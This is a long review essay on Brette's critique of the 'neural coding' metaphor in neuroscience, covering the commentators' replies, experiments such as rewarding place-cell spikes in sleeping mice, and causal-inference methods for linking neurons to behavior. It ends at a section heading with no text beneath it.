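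Barack and Jaegle also criticize the loop argument. They point out that a loop can consist of one-way relations, and they accuse Brette of a category mistake, treating a property of one kind of thing as if it belonged to another. The analysis of a code runs in a line from input to encoder to decoder to output, but the physical system that implements the code doesn't have to be linear.

Brette answered with the example of three gears, each of which touches the other two. Any two would turn if the third were removed, but all three together are stuck, because gears that touch must turn in opposite directions. If the first turns clockwise, the second must turn counterclockwise and the third clockwise, but the third also touches the first and so would have to turn counterclockwise. A set of gears can turn only if each gear can be painted one of two colors so that no two of the same color touch.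 Brette asks how a coding analysis could explain why some sets of gears turn and others don't.

The gears make a weaker case against decomposition than Brette suggests. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the speeds of three equal gears, with a minus sign for counterclockwise, the contacts require

s₂ = −s₁, s₃ = −s₂ and s₁ = −s₃

and the only solution is that all three speeds are zero. Each equation concerns just two gears. The pairwise rules, together with a list of which gears touch, fully explain why nothing moves. What would not explain it is a separate study of how each gear responds to a crank that the experimenter turns, with the other gears taken away. Many coding studies resemble that, since they relate each neuron to an external stimulus and say little about how the neurons affect one another. Brette makes this point as well, noting that researchers seldom describe one neuron as encoding another.

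Barack and Jaegle also appeal to the success of approximation. Engineers routinely replace a continuous process with a series of small steps, and in each step influence runs only one way. Take the earlier example of the stretch reflex, in which the muscle settles at the stretch x for which x = 12 − 3x. Suppose that in each step the muscle moves a tenth of the way toward the length that the current contraction would allow:

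x(next) = x + 0.1 × (12 − 3x − x)

Starting from zero, the stretch goes to 1.2, 1.92, 2.35 and 2.61 millimeters and keeps approaching 3, where the real loop would settle. But if the muscle moves the whole way in a single step, the same rule gives 12, then −24, then 84. The approximation works as long as the steps are short compared with the time the muscle takes to respond.

Barack and Jaegle add that deep learning programs built from discrete steps can produce handwriting, speech and the movements of a running humanoid. This shows that step-by-step models can reproduce a loop. It gives less support to coding explanations, because such an approximation has to specify what every part does to the next and how quickly, and a list of tuning curves specifies neither.

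### Forms passed along a chain of command

The reply's subtitle, "the bureaucratic model of the brain," is Brette's name for the picture he thinks coding language encourages. In it, an official receives an image and fills in a form headed "orientation." Another official reads that form together with others, applies some rules and fills in a new one, perhaps about how much the image resembles Jennifer Aniston. Reading a form does not change it, and a form can wait on a desk until somebody reads it. Officials have no discretion, because a change in one form would disrupt the work of all the later officials who apply fixed rules to it.

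Several commentators had connected codes with computers. Brette preferred the comparison with an office because people mean different things by "computer," and because a computer can simulate almost anything, so it is hard to see what a comparison with one rules out. Also, Adrian had used coding language long before computers were common. Brette noted that the sociologist Max Weber considered bureaucracy the most rational way to organize work, so the office comparison may once have seemed a compliment.

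Brette finds the model in a 2013 review by Charles Gilbert and Wu Li. They recognized that if V1 tuning curves depend on the animal's task, the meaning of a neuron's firing becomes uncertain. They answered that higher areas had instructed the V1 neurons to perform a certain calculation and would therefore interpret the result correctly. Brette asks what happens when a neuron gets instructions from several higher areas at once, and who coordinates those areas. Another question is what an official with an orientation form should do when the image contains no bar. A real office would send the applicant home or to another department.

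These are good questions for anyone who uses the word "instruction" without describing a mechanism. The model fits other coding research much less well. Panzeri and colleagues, for example, keep the word "code" but ask on which trials, and through which feature of the spikes, the information reaches the choice. It is also right to think that reading leaves the form unchanged. At most synapses, the receiving neuron does not alter the spike that has just arrived, and can influence the sender only afterward, through feedback connections or slower chemical signals. The more important difference is that a spike, unlike a form, can't wait to be read, because its effect on the receiving cell usually fades within a fraction of a second. Brette borrows an example from Björn Vickhoff's commentary, in which melody, harmony and rhythm have to coincide in time for there to be any music. An account of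 codes that omits timing misses this, but Brette has not shown that every account of codes must omit timing.

### Gallistel's receiver and the sun compass

C. R. Gallistel defended the larger theory, in which the brain receives messages from the world and performs operations on symbols. Brette had argued that an animal has no codebook for interpreting its own spikes. Gallistel answered that Shannon's theory includes a receiver, whose structure determines which messages are possible. A vending machine works somewhat like this. Its slot and levers sort objects by size and weight, so it doesn't have to be taught what a coin is. Similarly, an animal could be born with the set of messages it can receive.

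This answers the objection about the codebook, for the same reason that a receiver shaped by evolution does. But the receiver's structure determines only how many messages it can tell apart, not what they are about. A metal washer of the right size will also buy a drink, and only the machine's history and purpose make it correct to say that the washer was mistaken for a coin.

One of Gallistel's two main cases was color vision. A surface's reflectance profile is the share of light it reflects at each wavelength. In most natural surfaces this share changes smoothly across wavelengths, so a few numbers can summarize most of the profile. Gallistel claimed that the brain's way of encoding color captures much of the information available from these profiles. Brette doubts this for two reasons. The first is that the evidence comes from behavior, not from recordings of neurons. The second is that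 species living among the same surfaces can have color vision with different numbers of dimensions, so the statistics of natural scenes cannot by themselves explain why an animal sees color as it does. The second reason is sound, but Gallistel's claim could still be true of a single species. People may capture most of the information in the profiles even though another animal living among the same surfaces captures less.

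The other case was the sun compass of bees. A bee that navigates by the sun has to allow for the sun's movement. Suppose its food is due south, at 180 degrees on the compass, and the morning sun is at 120 degrees. The food is then 180 − 120 = 60 degrees to the right of the sun, so the bee must keep the sun 60 degrees to its left. By afternoon the sun has moved to 240 degrees, the difference is −60, and the bee must keep the sun 60 degrees to its right. Gallistel concluded that the brain must subtract the sun's direction from the desired course and must therefore encode both angles.

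Brette replied that the behavior supports only the "as if" claim that bees fly as if their brains subtracted one angle from another. The "realist" claim is that the brain contains neural variables that stand for the two angles and subtracts one from the other. He took this distinction from Dobromir Rahnev's commentary on theories of the Bayesian brain. Brette also denied that neural codes could serve as Gallistel's symbols, because a code's meaning changes with context and because spikes vanish as soon as they occur, leaving nothing to manipulate.

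Behavior can reveal more than this answer allows. Imagine an insect that flies to each of ten feeding places at ten different times of day. It could remember 100 angles to the sun, one for each combination of place and time. Or it could remember 20 directions, one for the course to each place and one for the sun at each time, and combine them as needed. Insects using these two methods would fly identically on familiar trips. But suppose an experimenter lets each insect visit a new place only in the morning and then releases it in the afternoon. The insect that remembers a separate angle for each combination has none for that trip, but the other can work one out. A successful flight would be evidence that something inside the animal keeps the two directions separate and combines them in a way equivalent to subtraction.

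That is a conclusion about the brain, though an abstract one. A physiologist couldn't use it to decide whether to look for firing rates, precisely timed spikes or a bump of activity that shifts around a ring of neurons. Gallistel's argument supports the existence of internal variables with certain relations to each other, but Brette is right that it doesn't identify them with any measured neural code. The complaint that spikes vanish is weaker, since a brief spike can leave a lasting change in the cells that receive it.

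### Models as guides to the brain

Gauthier, Loula and colleagues (2019), in *From mental representations to neural codes*, proposed working from behavior to neurons in stages. Researchers start with the task an animal solves, build computational models that can solve it, and test the models against the animal's behavior. They then use the variables in the successful models to decide what to look for in neural recordings. Data from several levels, from behavior to neural activity, narrow the range of acceptable models. Gauthier and colleagues thought this program answered Brette's worries about neural codes.

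They cite research on dopamine, which shows the method at its best. Many models of learning contain a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives, r, and the reward it expected, V:

δ = r − V

If an animal expects one drop of juice and gets it, the prediction error is 0. An unexpected drop gives +1, and the absence of an expected drop gives −1. A neuron that merely responded to juice would also fire for the expected drop, so researchers could use the model to decide what to measure. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that the activity of dopamine neurons follows this error. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested whether that activity affects learning. They reported that activating the neurons at the time of a reward made rats learn about a cue they would otherwise have learned little about.

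Brette objects to the word "must" in the commentary's claim that neural codes "must" implement the representations of empirically validated models. If the validation comes from behavior, it supports only an "as if" claim, because a different model might predict the same behavior using different internal variables. Brette traces the method to the vision scientist David Marr, who separated what a system computes from the algorithm it uses and from the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. Studying these in order makes sense for a computer, because its designers kept its physics from interfering with its logic. Brette cites Tony Bell's argument that nothing keeps physics and logic separate in a brain.

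The criticism refutes the "must" but not the program. A model can be a useful guide even if some of its variables turn out to have no counterpart in the brain, as long as researchers are prepared to find that out. Brette also does not reject representation as such. A cat can turn its eyes toward the source of a 100-microsecond click after the sound has ended. Brette agrees that the cat acts on something abstract, the position of the source, but he denies that this means some group of neurons encodes the position in its firing.

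### Recordings from the wrong cells

Brette uses the lateral superior olive (LSO), in the brainstem, as an example of how the search for model variables can go wrong. The standard model of how animals locate high-pitched sounds subtracts the sound level at one ear from the level at the other. Physiologists found LSO neurons whose firing rates varied with this difference, as the model required.

In *Principal cells of the brainstem's interaural sound level detector are temporal differentiators* (2018), Franken, Joris and Smith recorded from individual LSO neurons in living Mongolian gerbils by attaching a fine glass pipette to each cell, and labeled the cells so that they could identify their types afterward. Since the earliest recordings, physiologists had reported that the principal cells, the main output neurons of the LSO, fire steadily for as long as a sound lasts. The labeled principal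 cells responded only at the start of a sound. Their electrical properties were also fast, which suggests that timing is important to their function. Earlier researchers had seen such brief responses but had mostly ignored them, and some had taken them for a sign that the cell was unhealthy.

According to *Cellular and synaptic specializations for sub-millisecond precision in the mammalian auditory brainstem* (2025), principal cells make up about 75 percent of the neurons in the LSO. If physiologists had sampled ten cells at random, the chance of missing principal cells would have been 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million, so their sample was evidently far from random. An extracellular electrode detects a neuron only when it spikes, and a neuron that fires throughout a sound is much easier to find and study than one that fires once at the beginning. That part of the error came from sampling,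 and researchers could have made it without the idea of neural codes.

Scientists' expectations explain why nobody corrected the mistake for so long. Benichoux and Tollin (2018), in *These are not the neurons you are looking for*, called the study a good example of how prior expectations can mislead scientists without their noticing. Physiologists who believed that the LSO encodes a level difference through a steady firing rate had a reason to treat steady cells as typical and brief responses as signs of damage. Brette goes further, calling the support for the standard model "a fiction fueled by the coding narrative."

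But the expectation came from a particular hypothesis about one structure, and a physiologist could hold that hypothesis while saying only that LSO cells "respond to" level differences. Franken and colleagues describe the LSO's supposed job as coding these differences, yet they discovered the mistake. Coding language may have made a good tuning curve look like the end of the investigation. Someone following Perkel and Bullock's requirement of evidence about the target cells would have asked much earlier whether the recorded neurons sent their axons to the next stage.

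Later research has not settled what the LSO is for. Haragopal and Winters (2023), in *Principal neuron diversity in the murine lateral superior olive*, describe recent reports suggesting that the LSO mainly detects differences in timing between the ears. They also note that principal cells that excite their targets connect to higher centers differently from those that inhibit them. The 2025 review still calls the LSO a key part of the pathway for level differences. A neuron that fires only at the start of a sound can still fire more or less readily depending on the level at each ear. The discovery overturned the account of how the output cells respond, but left open how far the LSO contributes to judging level.

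### Rewarding the spikes of a sleeping mouse

Chloé Huetz and colleagues appealed to experiments that change neural activity directly. They cited stimulation of the auditory nerve, and stimulation of the visual cortex, which biases what people see. But they denied that such effects prove there is an invariant code, in which a given pattern of activity always means the same thing. Cochlear implants support both points. Their electrodes stimulate a deaf person's auditory nerve, and many users come to understand speech. But the artificial activity is much cruder than natural activity, and users usually improve over months of practice, so the brain apparently adjusts to what it receives.

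An experiment on place cells provides subtler evidence. These are neurons in the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, and each fires mainly when the animal is in a particular area, called the cell's place field. In an awake animal, firing and location normally go together, so it is hard to tell which matters for learning. During sleep, the cells fire again while the animal lies still. De Lavilléon, Lacroix and colleagues (2015) used this separation in *Explicit memory creation during sleep demonstrates a causal role of place cells in navigation*.

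They implanted recording electrodes in the hippocampus of mice and a stimulating electrode in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibers whose stimulation is rewarding. Each mouse first explored an arena while the researchers identified one place cell and its place field. The mouse then slept for an hour. Whenever the equipment detected a spike from the chosen cell, it waited 2 milliseconds and then stimulated the bundle for a tenth of a second. The mouse received hundreds of these rewards, nearly all in deep sleep and none while it was in the place field. After waking, it explored the arena again without reward.

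| | Mice | Time in the place field, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Reward tied to the cell's spikes while awake | 5 | 4 to 5 times as long |
| Reward tied to the cell's spikes during sleep | 5 | 4 to 5 times as long |

The mice in the sleep group also reached the place field sooner than before, and their paths suggested they headed straight for it. The preference weakened over the next few trials, as expected when no reward appears. Stimulation that a mouse did not find rewarding produced no preference. Across seven mice, the increase in time spent in the field after sleep correlated with how much each mouse had worked for the stimulation in a separate test while awake (r = 0.85).

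The groups were small, and de Lavilléon and colleagues did not assign the mice at random or analyze the data blind to condition. They report P = 0.043 for the increase in each group, using an approximation suited to larger samples. If each mouse had been equally likely to change in either direction, all five in a group would have changed the same way about 6 percent of the time (2 cases in 32). The size of the effect and the control stimulation are more persuasive than the P value.

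For Brette's argument, the sleep group matters much more than the awake group. An awake mouse received its rewards in the place where the cell fires, so it could have learned about the place from what it saw there. The mice in the sleep group never received a reward in the arena. The only connection between the reward and the location was that the cell's spikes had accompanied both, yet the mice still went to the location. This is better evidence than a tuning curve that activity in the hippocampus stands for a place to the animal, and the mice did not need a codebook to do this.

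It is less certain that the chosen cell caused the change in the mouse's behavior. The researchers paired the cell's spikes with a reward but did not change the spikes. Over a third of the stimulations in deep sleep occurred during sharp-wave ripples. These are short bursts in which many hippocampal neurons fire together, often in patterns that resemble those of earlier exploration, so other cells with nearby place fields were probably active at the same moments. If the chosen cell were like neuron B and its companions like neuron A, rewarding its spikes would still have strengthened the companions' effect, and the mouse would have gone to the same place. Silencing the chosen cell while the mouse explored would help distinguish these possibilities. The experiment also cannot show whether the brain responded to the rate of the cell's spikes, their timing or the pattern across the group, because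 the researchers never varied one of these while holding the others constant.

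## The critique recast as a question of causal inference (2019–2026)

Several commentators agreed with Brette that a tuning curve does not show what an animal uses, but they thought better experiments could show it. In *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question*, Jones and Kording (2019) argue that most neuroscientists want to know how neurons contribute to the chain from stimulus to behavior, which is a statistical question about mediation. Words such as "encode" and "represent" suggest that a study has answered this question, but the usual methods cannot answer it. Jones and Kording include their own papers in this criticism. They exempt engineers who use brain activity to control prosthetics, because a signal can be useful for that whether or not it causes anything in the brain.

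### Estimating an effect from recordings

Suppose an experimenter notes three quantities on each trial: the stimulus s, the recorded activity r and the behavior b. If s influences b only by way of r, the effect of r on b is

Cov(s,b) / Cov(s,r)

where Cov, the covariance, measures how much two quantities vary together. Say each extra unit of s adds 2 units to r, and each unit of r adds 1.5 to b. One unit of s then adds 3 to b, and dividing 3 by 2 recovers the 1.5. Statisticians call s an instrumental variable, because the experimenter can use it to move r from outside.

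The formula works even if something hidden affects both the activity and the behavior. Let w be the animal's alertness, which nobody measures:

r = 2s + w

b = 1.5r + 4w

If s and w vary independently, each with variance 1, the slope of b against r is 2.3 across all trials and 5.5 among trials with the same stimulus. Both slopes are too high because alertness raises both r and b. The formula still gives 1.5 because the experimenter chooses s without regard to w.

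A second route from stimulus to behavior does defeat the formula. Suppose that

r = 2s, u = s and b = 3u

where u is the activity of neurons that the experimenter did not record. Cov(s,b) is now three times the variance of s, and Cov(s,r) is twice the variance of s, so the formula again gives 1.5. But r has no effect on b, just as neuron B had no effect on the animal's turning. The error can also go the other way. If b = 1.5r − 3u, the two routes cancel and the behavior never changes with the stimulus. The formula then gives 0, although r has a real effect of 1.5. Experimenters record only a tiny proportion of an animal's neurons, so they can rarely rule out a second route, and Jones and Kording warn that the estimate can then be wrong by any amount.

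Standard mediation analysis allows for a second route, but it assumes that nothing unmeasured influences both r and b. *Estimating Causal Mediation Effects under Correlated Errors* (2014) describes a brain-scanning experiment that violates this assumption. The stimulus was random, r was the activation of one motor area and b the activation of another, and activity unrelated to the task affected both areas. The paper proposes a statistical model that estimates the hidden influence and corrects for it, which helps only if the model is right. Someone who has only recordings therefore has to assume that either the second route or the hidden influence is absent, and a brain probably contains both.

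A laser makes a better instrumental variable than a sound or a picture, because a sound or a picture affects behavior through many neurons at once. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) proposes using optogenetic stimulation to measure how strongly one neuron in a fly affects another. In simulations of the whole fly brain, hidden influences biased the results of ordinary regression, while the instrumental-variable estimate approached the true value as data accumulated. It converged very slowly, however, because any neuron might affect a huge number of others. The paper therefore proposes starting from the fly's connectome, the map of its neural wiring. An accurate map reduces the data needed by orders of magnitude, and enough data will correct an inaccurate one. The method estimates direct effects between neurons, so a researcher would still have to trace those effects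 to behavior.

### Four kinds of evidence

Jones and Kording list four kinds of evidence that together make a claim of mediation more believable.

| Evidence | What the experimenter finds | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The activity varies with the relevant part of the stimulus and with the behavior | Neurons that have nothing to do with the task |
| Necessity | The behavior disappears when the experimenter inactivates the neurons | Bystanders such as neuron B |
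| Sufficiency | The behavior occurs when the experimenter activates the neurons | Things the brain merely needs in order to work, such as its blood supply |
| Exclusion | Parallel pathways do not show the same activity | A second route such as u |

Exclusion is the hardest to establish, because it concerns neurons outside the recorded group. Jones and Kording call such experiments "beautiful" but rare, and generally not feasible in mammals. Their example is Kawashima and colleagues' 2016 study of serotonin neurons and short-term motor learning.

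Tests of necessity, which researchers on artificial networks call ablation, can mislead in both directions. If a second neuron could take over from neuron A, silencing A would change nothing, even though A normally steers the animal. Silencing can also make a brain area seem indispensable when it isn't. In *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025) silenced the visual area V1 in mice that were detecting faint stimuli. Brief silencing drastically reduced their performance, but when the silencing continued, the mice recovered. The recovery doesn't show that V1 normally plays no part, since other areas may have learned to compensate.

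Silencing one brain area can also disrupt a distant area that performs the function being studied, because the distant area suddenly loses input. This effect is known as diaschisis. Barack, Miller and colleagues (2022) warn in *A call for more clarity around causality in neuroscience* that it can lead researchers to wrongly attribute the function to the area they silenced.

Sufficiency is also hard to establish, because light usually reaches many neurons at once. Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues (2023) point out in *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics* that any of the stimulated neurons could have produced the effect. *Optogenetic Modulation Fraction* (2026) adds that experimenters almost never test directly whether the light affects the targeted neurons as intended. A neuron whose firing changes after the flash may have responded to the light or to other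 neurons that did.

In another commentary, Gulli proposed a checklist of tests and argued that scientists must base causal inferences on "aggregated evidence." Gulli thought agreeing on how to reach causal conclusions would be more useful than prescribing the wording of correlational studies. Combining tests helps when they have different weaknesses. A group of neurons is unlikely to pass a necessity test because of diaschisis and also pass a sufficiency test because the light spread too far.

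But several tests can share a weakness. If neurons A and B are neighbors and every flash of light affects both, B can seem to cause a turn that only A causes. The pair's activity correlates with the behavior, silencing both abolishes correct turning, and driving both produces a turn. Only a method that affects A without B would separate their roles.

### What could the brain decode?

De-Wit, Ekroll and colleagues (2019), in *Is information theory, or the assumptions that surround it, holding back neuroscience?*, defended information theory and blamed the assumptions neuroscientists combine with it. They criticized researchers for giving too little thought to which receiver and channel are appropriate, for concentrating on decoding parts, and for assuming that perception is a faithful copy of the world. For them, the important question is what the brain, rather than an experimenter, could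 decode from neural activity.

Brette replied that the brain can "decode" only in a metaphorical sense. But the question doesn't depend on that word. Researchers can apply Jones and Kording's tests with V2's activity in place of the behavior to find out which differences in V1's activity affect V2.

Recordings from both areas would not replace these tests. *Identification of interacting neural populations* (2023) warns that Granger causality gives evidence about causes only when a hidden common cause is very unlikely, for instance because the experimenter randomly assigned the values of one variable.

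### A parking lot and three gears

Brette's main answer to Gulli, and to Jones and Kording, was that all these tests can succeed without explaining how a system works. Brette imagined an office building with ten parking spaces and twelve employees. When those who arrive late complain that they have to look for parking in the street, the boss, who comes in early and always finds a space, tells them to get up earlier. The evidence seems to support this advice, because arrival time correlates with finding a space, and any one person who starts coming earlier will find one. But if everybody comes half an hour earlier, two people will still be without a space.

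Brette accepts that arrival time causes an employee to find a parking space, in the narrow sense that it makes a difference when everything else is held equal. But he considers that sense nearly irrelevant to understanding the parking lot, and misleading to anyone who wants to improve it. In his view, many systems contain parts whose relation can't be described as "A causes B," so a checklist for establishing causes does not apply to them.

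The parking lot doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Its rule is that an employee gets a space if fewer than ten others arrive first. If the eleventh person to arrive starts coming first, that person gains a space, and whoever used to arrive tenth loses one. An experimenter who followed only the person who changed would miss the loss, but one who counted all the parked cars would see that the total was still ten. The boss's proposal to change twelve arrival times at once is also an intervention, and its failure is a causal fact about the parking lot. The boss wrongly inferred the effect of changing every arrival time from the effect of changing one. Neuroscientists could make the same mistake with neurons that inhibit one another, because stimulating any one of them might make it win the competition even though stimulating them all could not make them all win.

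Brette's other example was the set of three gears that lock together. Removing any one of them frees the rest, so by the necessity test each gear is a cause of the jam. *Lost in translation* calls such a factor an INUS condition, the philosophers' term for an insufficient but necessary part of a set of factors that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the result. One gear can't cause a jam alone. The three together can, but so can a stone between the teeth of two gears. The article argues that scientists prefer short chains of causes partly because nobody can think through a model with a thousand factors, and that this preference works badly in complex systems.

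The gear example is an argument against studying parts in isolation, but not against intervening. An experimenter who tried to turn the first gear with all three mounted would find that none of them moves.

Neuroscientists can likewise intervene while the rest of the system is working. *Single-Cell Perturbations Reveal Selective Modulation of Causal Connectivity During Decision-Making* describes an experiment on mice running through a virtual maze. The researchers chose neurons by what they responded to in the maze, then stimulated single cells during the task and measured the effect on other neurons. In 11 of 20 sessions, they stimulated the same cells again after the task, with the screen dark. As the title indicates, neurons' influence on one another changed selectively during decision-making, which a measurement made only in the dark would have missed.

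Brette is right, then, that a list of single effects is not an explanation. Jones and Kording do not claim otherwise. They too call for theories that can deal with circular causality, and Brette quotes their call with approval.

### Choosing between models

Brette recommends building a model of the whole system that is consistent with the measurements, with the emphasis on how its parts are organized. But several models may be equally consistent. In *Identifying Neural Source Dynamics from Unknown Local Interventions* (2026), systems with different internal dynamics produced exactly the same average responses when undisturbed. Local changes to a system could reveal its dynamics, even when the researcher did not know exactly what each change had done. The method became less accurate when the data were noisy, when a change was not confined to one place, or when the researcher's model of the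 measurement was wrong. Using it on living brains would require calibration that the study did not attempt.

The same problem occurs in research on decisions in which an animal has to add up evidence over several seconds. *Neural circuit models for evidence accumulation through choice-selective sequences* notes that correlational analyses cannot distinguish neurons that accumulate the evidence from neurons that read out a total accumulated elsewhere. Some of the models it compares fit the recordings equally well but predict different effects of optogenetic stimulation.

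*Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* uses such predictions to compare models of cortical circuits. In the laboratory, experimenters usually silence a cortical area by strongly activating its inhibitory neurons, so the researchers did the same to the simulated inhibitory neurons. They silenced the circuit at different stages of a task, including during a whisker stimulus and in the interval before a sound. This combines the model that Brette asks for with the interventions that Jones and Kording ask for. Predicting the results of interventions that a model has not been fitted to is a much harder test than only reproducing recordings.

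Longer recordings are no substitute. Jalaldoust and Zabeh (2025), in *A Causal Formulation of Spike-Wave Duality*, cite a theorem that no amount of observation can settle a causal question without either causal assumptions or experiments. They discuss brain waves, the rhythmic electrical activity of large groups of neurons. Waves might influence behavior, or they might be a by-product of the spikes that do. Jalaldoust and Zabeh call the waves W epiphenomenal to the behavior B, given the recorded spikes S, if

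P(B | S; do(W)) = P(B | S)

where do(W) means that an experimenter sets the waves and overrides whatever normally produces them. In other words, forcing the waves to change makes no difference to the behavior one should expect from the spikes.

The definition is precise, but whether something counts as epiphenomenal depends on what S contains. In the two-neuron example, the activity of the movement circuit determines which way the animal turns, so neuron A counts as epiphenomenal if S includes that activity, even though silencing A changes the turn. Waves that acted entirely through recorded spikes could also count as epiphenomenal if the researcher had recorded every common cause of waves and behavior as well. Something epiphenomenal in this sense can therefore still affect behavior. To find out whether waves have any effect at all, a researcher can compare P(B; do(W)) with P(B).

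More data can even make a false positive more likely. Caie and Blohm (2024), in *History-dependence shapes causal inference of brain-behaviour relationships*, consider two independent random walks, quantities that go up or down by chance at every step. One could represent slow changes in a neuron's firing and the other slow changes in an animal's behavior. The two often appear correlated within a session because each tends to drift away from where it began. A standard significance test assumes that the measurements are independent, so the risk of a false positive grows with the length of the session.

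Caie and Blohm argue that even interventions are guaranteed to solve this problem only if the researcher knows the hidden dynamics between the intervention and what is measured. That is a high standard, but choosing at random which trials receive stimulation makes the stimulation independent of any drift that would have happened anyway. Their warning matters most when the effects of stimulation carry over from one trial to the next, as they may if stimulation changes the connections between neurons.

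### Several meanings of "cause"

Part of the disagreement arises because researchers use the word "cause" in different senses. Barack and colleagues give the example of an animal that has learned to fear a sound. Many neuroscientists would say that processing in the amygdala, a structure important for fearful memories, causes the fear behavior, and that the ear does not. They are using "cause" in the sense that the philosopher Ned Hall calls production, where the causes of something are the events most responsible for bringing it about. In a broader sense, called dependence, anything that makes a difference to the behavior is a cause, including the ear. In a third sense, which Barack and colleagues call demonstration, the word applies only to influences that remain when an experimenter randomizes the activity.

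Randomizing activity in the ear would disrupt the fear response just as randomizing it in the amygdala would. The ear could also pass Jones and Kording's tests of necessity and sufficiency, since a deafened animal would not react to the sound, and artificial stimulation that mimicked the sound might well frighten it. These tests show that the response depends on both structures, so a researcher who says that the amygdala is the cause and the ear is not needs further evidence about what each contributes, such as whether the ear is equally involved in every other behavior that relies on hearing. Barack and colleagues ask researchers to state which meaning of "cause" they intend. They also advise against ranking stimulation and silencing above all other methods, because the brain is so interconnected that those experiments are hard to interpret.

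The term "mechanism" is no clearer. Ross and Bassett (2024), in *Causation in neuroscience*, found that some neuroscientists use it only for detailed, small-scale physical processes, others for almost any system of causes, and others for something that isn't causal at all. The ambiguity matters in practice because journals and funders ask for research on mechanisms. Ross and Bassett also distinguish between knowing that activity in one area causes an outcome and knowing how it does so, which is close to Brette's complaint about the parking lot.

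Potter and Mitchell (2025), in *Beyond Mechanism*, develop that complaint at length. They object to a "driving" view of the brain, in which each neuron sets off the next like a row of dominoes until the animal moves. Experimenters can now control an animal's behavior by switching on neurons that appear both necessary and sufficient for it. Potter and Mitchell accept these results but deny that the results fully explain the behavior, because they leave out cognition, the rest of the brain and the animal's history. They quote Alex Gomez-Marin's remark that such an experiment really shows that "it is sufficient for us to activate circuit X."

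Potter and Mitchell's main addition is criterial causation, a term from the neuroscientist Peter Tse. A neuron fires only if its inputs meet certain conditions, which depend on its synapses and its current state. In the two-neuron example, driving A to 20 spikes turns the animal right because the movement circuit has a threshold of 15. If the threshold were 25, the same 20 spikes would leave the animal turning left. They also borrow the philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes. The appearance of food triggers a mouse's feeding. The evolution and learning that shaped the mouse's nervous system are structuring causes, which explain why food leads to feeding rather than something else.

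Experimenters can still use causal tests, because a threshold is also a variable. If they could change it while keeping A's spikes the same, the behavior would change. But Potter and Mitchell do give a good reason to expect that stimulating a neuron will have the same effect only while the rest of the circuit stays the same. Synapses change with experience, so neurons that are sufficient for a behavior today may not be after the animal learns something new.

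In *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience*, The Transmitter's discussion of Potter and Mitchell's paper, the philosopher Aliya Rumana agreed that neuroscientists pay too much attention to triggering causes but thought that they might overestimate the problem. Rumana argued that finding a triggering cause is often the first step toward finding the structure behind it. For example, brain scans had linked the ability to stop an action already under way to a region in the right frontal lobe. This led researchers to examine the region's connections, and in 2004 Adam Aron and Russell Poldrack proposed that its signal takes a shorter pathway than the original command and so can catch up with it.

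Rumana also pointed out that neuroscientists usually discover what makes a neuron fire by changing the animal's task rather than the neuron. Mitchell replied that neurons do nothing in isolation, and that tightly controlled tasks had made them look more specialized than they are. Varying the task is a sensible way to learn what a neuron responds to, but it has the same limits as a tuning curve.

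## What a representation needs besides correlation (2019–2026)

Causal tests can show that a neuron's activity changes what an animal does, but not that the activity stands for anything. All but four of the commentaries on Brette's article mentioned representation. Several commentators thought the problem with representation was more fundamental than Brette had said, and others thought it was a different problem. In the following years, philosophers and neuroscientists tried to specify what evidence a claim about representation requires.

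### Encodings and their interpreters

Mirski and Bickhard (2019), in *Encodingism is not just a bad metaphor*, argue that the mistake Brette found in neuroscience harms any model of cognition that contains it. Their reason, which resembles Brette's point about the Rosetta Stone, is that an interpreter would already have to know both sides of the encoding and how they are related, which is the knowledge a theory of the mind is supposed to explain.

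Bickhard's alternative is that an animal represents something when its internal processes anticipate what would happen if it acted in a certain way. On this account, a frog that is ready to catch a fly anticipates that flicking its tongue will bring in food. If it catches a pebble, the anticipation was wrong, and the frog can register the failure without comparing its neural activity with the world. A bare correspondence cannot be wrong in this way, because if a neuron fires for pebbles as well as flies, its firing corresponds to both.

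This is an improvement, but the experimental problem remains. Some particular activity must make the frog ready for a fly rather than a worm, and a physiologist would still have to find it with the usual recordings and interventions.

In their commentary, Lehky and Sereno proposed another solution, that the responses of a population of neurons could have meaning through their relations to one another, without reference to anything outside. Brette answered that the observer notices these relations, and that the responses have them without representing them. That is true of the relations alone, but they can affect behavior through a neuron that receives the responses. Suppose sound X excites cells 1 and 2, sound Y cells 2 and 3, and sound Z cells 3 and 4. A neuron that has learned to respond to X by adding up cells 1 and 2 gets its full input from X, half of it from Y and none from Z. The animal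 may then treat Y as somewhat like X, although nobody has compared the patterns.

### The experimenter's world and the animal's

Gomez-Marin (2019) argues in *Computational neuroscience needs theoretical ethology* that coding language reveals an anthropomorphic bias: "we can, therefore they must." The experimenter can read the angle of a bar from the spikes and so assumes that the animal does too. Gomez-Marin calls this a clash of Umwelts. An Umwelt is the world as it exists for a particular animal, made up of the things that matter to it.

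Brette illustrates the idea with a children's book in which some animals find a potty. The frog takes it for a bathtub, the dog for a bowl and the mouse for a slide. A researcher who varied the width of the potty might well get tuning curves from all three animals without learning that the dog wants to drink from it.

In his commentary, Fred Keijzer asked whether even "the brain" is a helpful metaphor. He objected to treating the animal as a device that converts stimuli into behavior, and Brette repeated this objection against Schultz and Gava.

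Scientists who study the whole loop from sensing to acting and back, instead of looking for codes, need a way to divide it into manageable parts. Cisek (2019), in *A sensorimotor alternative to coding is possible*, proposes using evolutionary history. Researchers would trace how the systems that link sensing to movement separated and specialized among an animal's ancestors, then interpret neural activity by its role in one of those systems. Cisek calls such activity a pragmatic representation, "activity that doesn't describe the world but instead mediates interaction with it."

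People also use the word "representation" much more loosely or much more strictly. In an email quoted in the forum thread *Affordance Competition Hypothesis*, Cisek notes that some people apply it to any correlation, which would make a heartbeat represent running speed. Others believe the brain must contain a copy of the outside world, which raises the question of who looks at the copy.

Suppose a neuron fires fast when a hungry animal sees food on its left, but slowly when the animal is full and sees the same food. This effect of hunger is noise if the neuron's job is to describe where the food is, but useful if its job is to steer the animal, because a full animal has less reason to turn. Recordings alone cannot settle which job the neuron has.

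### Harnad's defense of a harmless word

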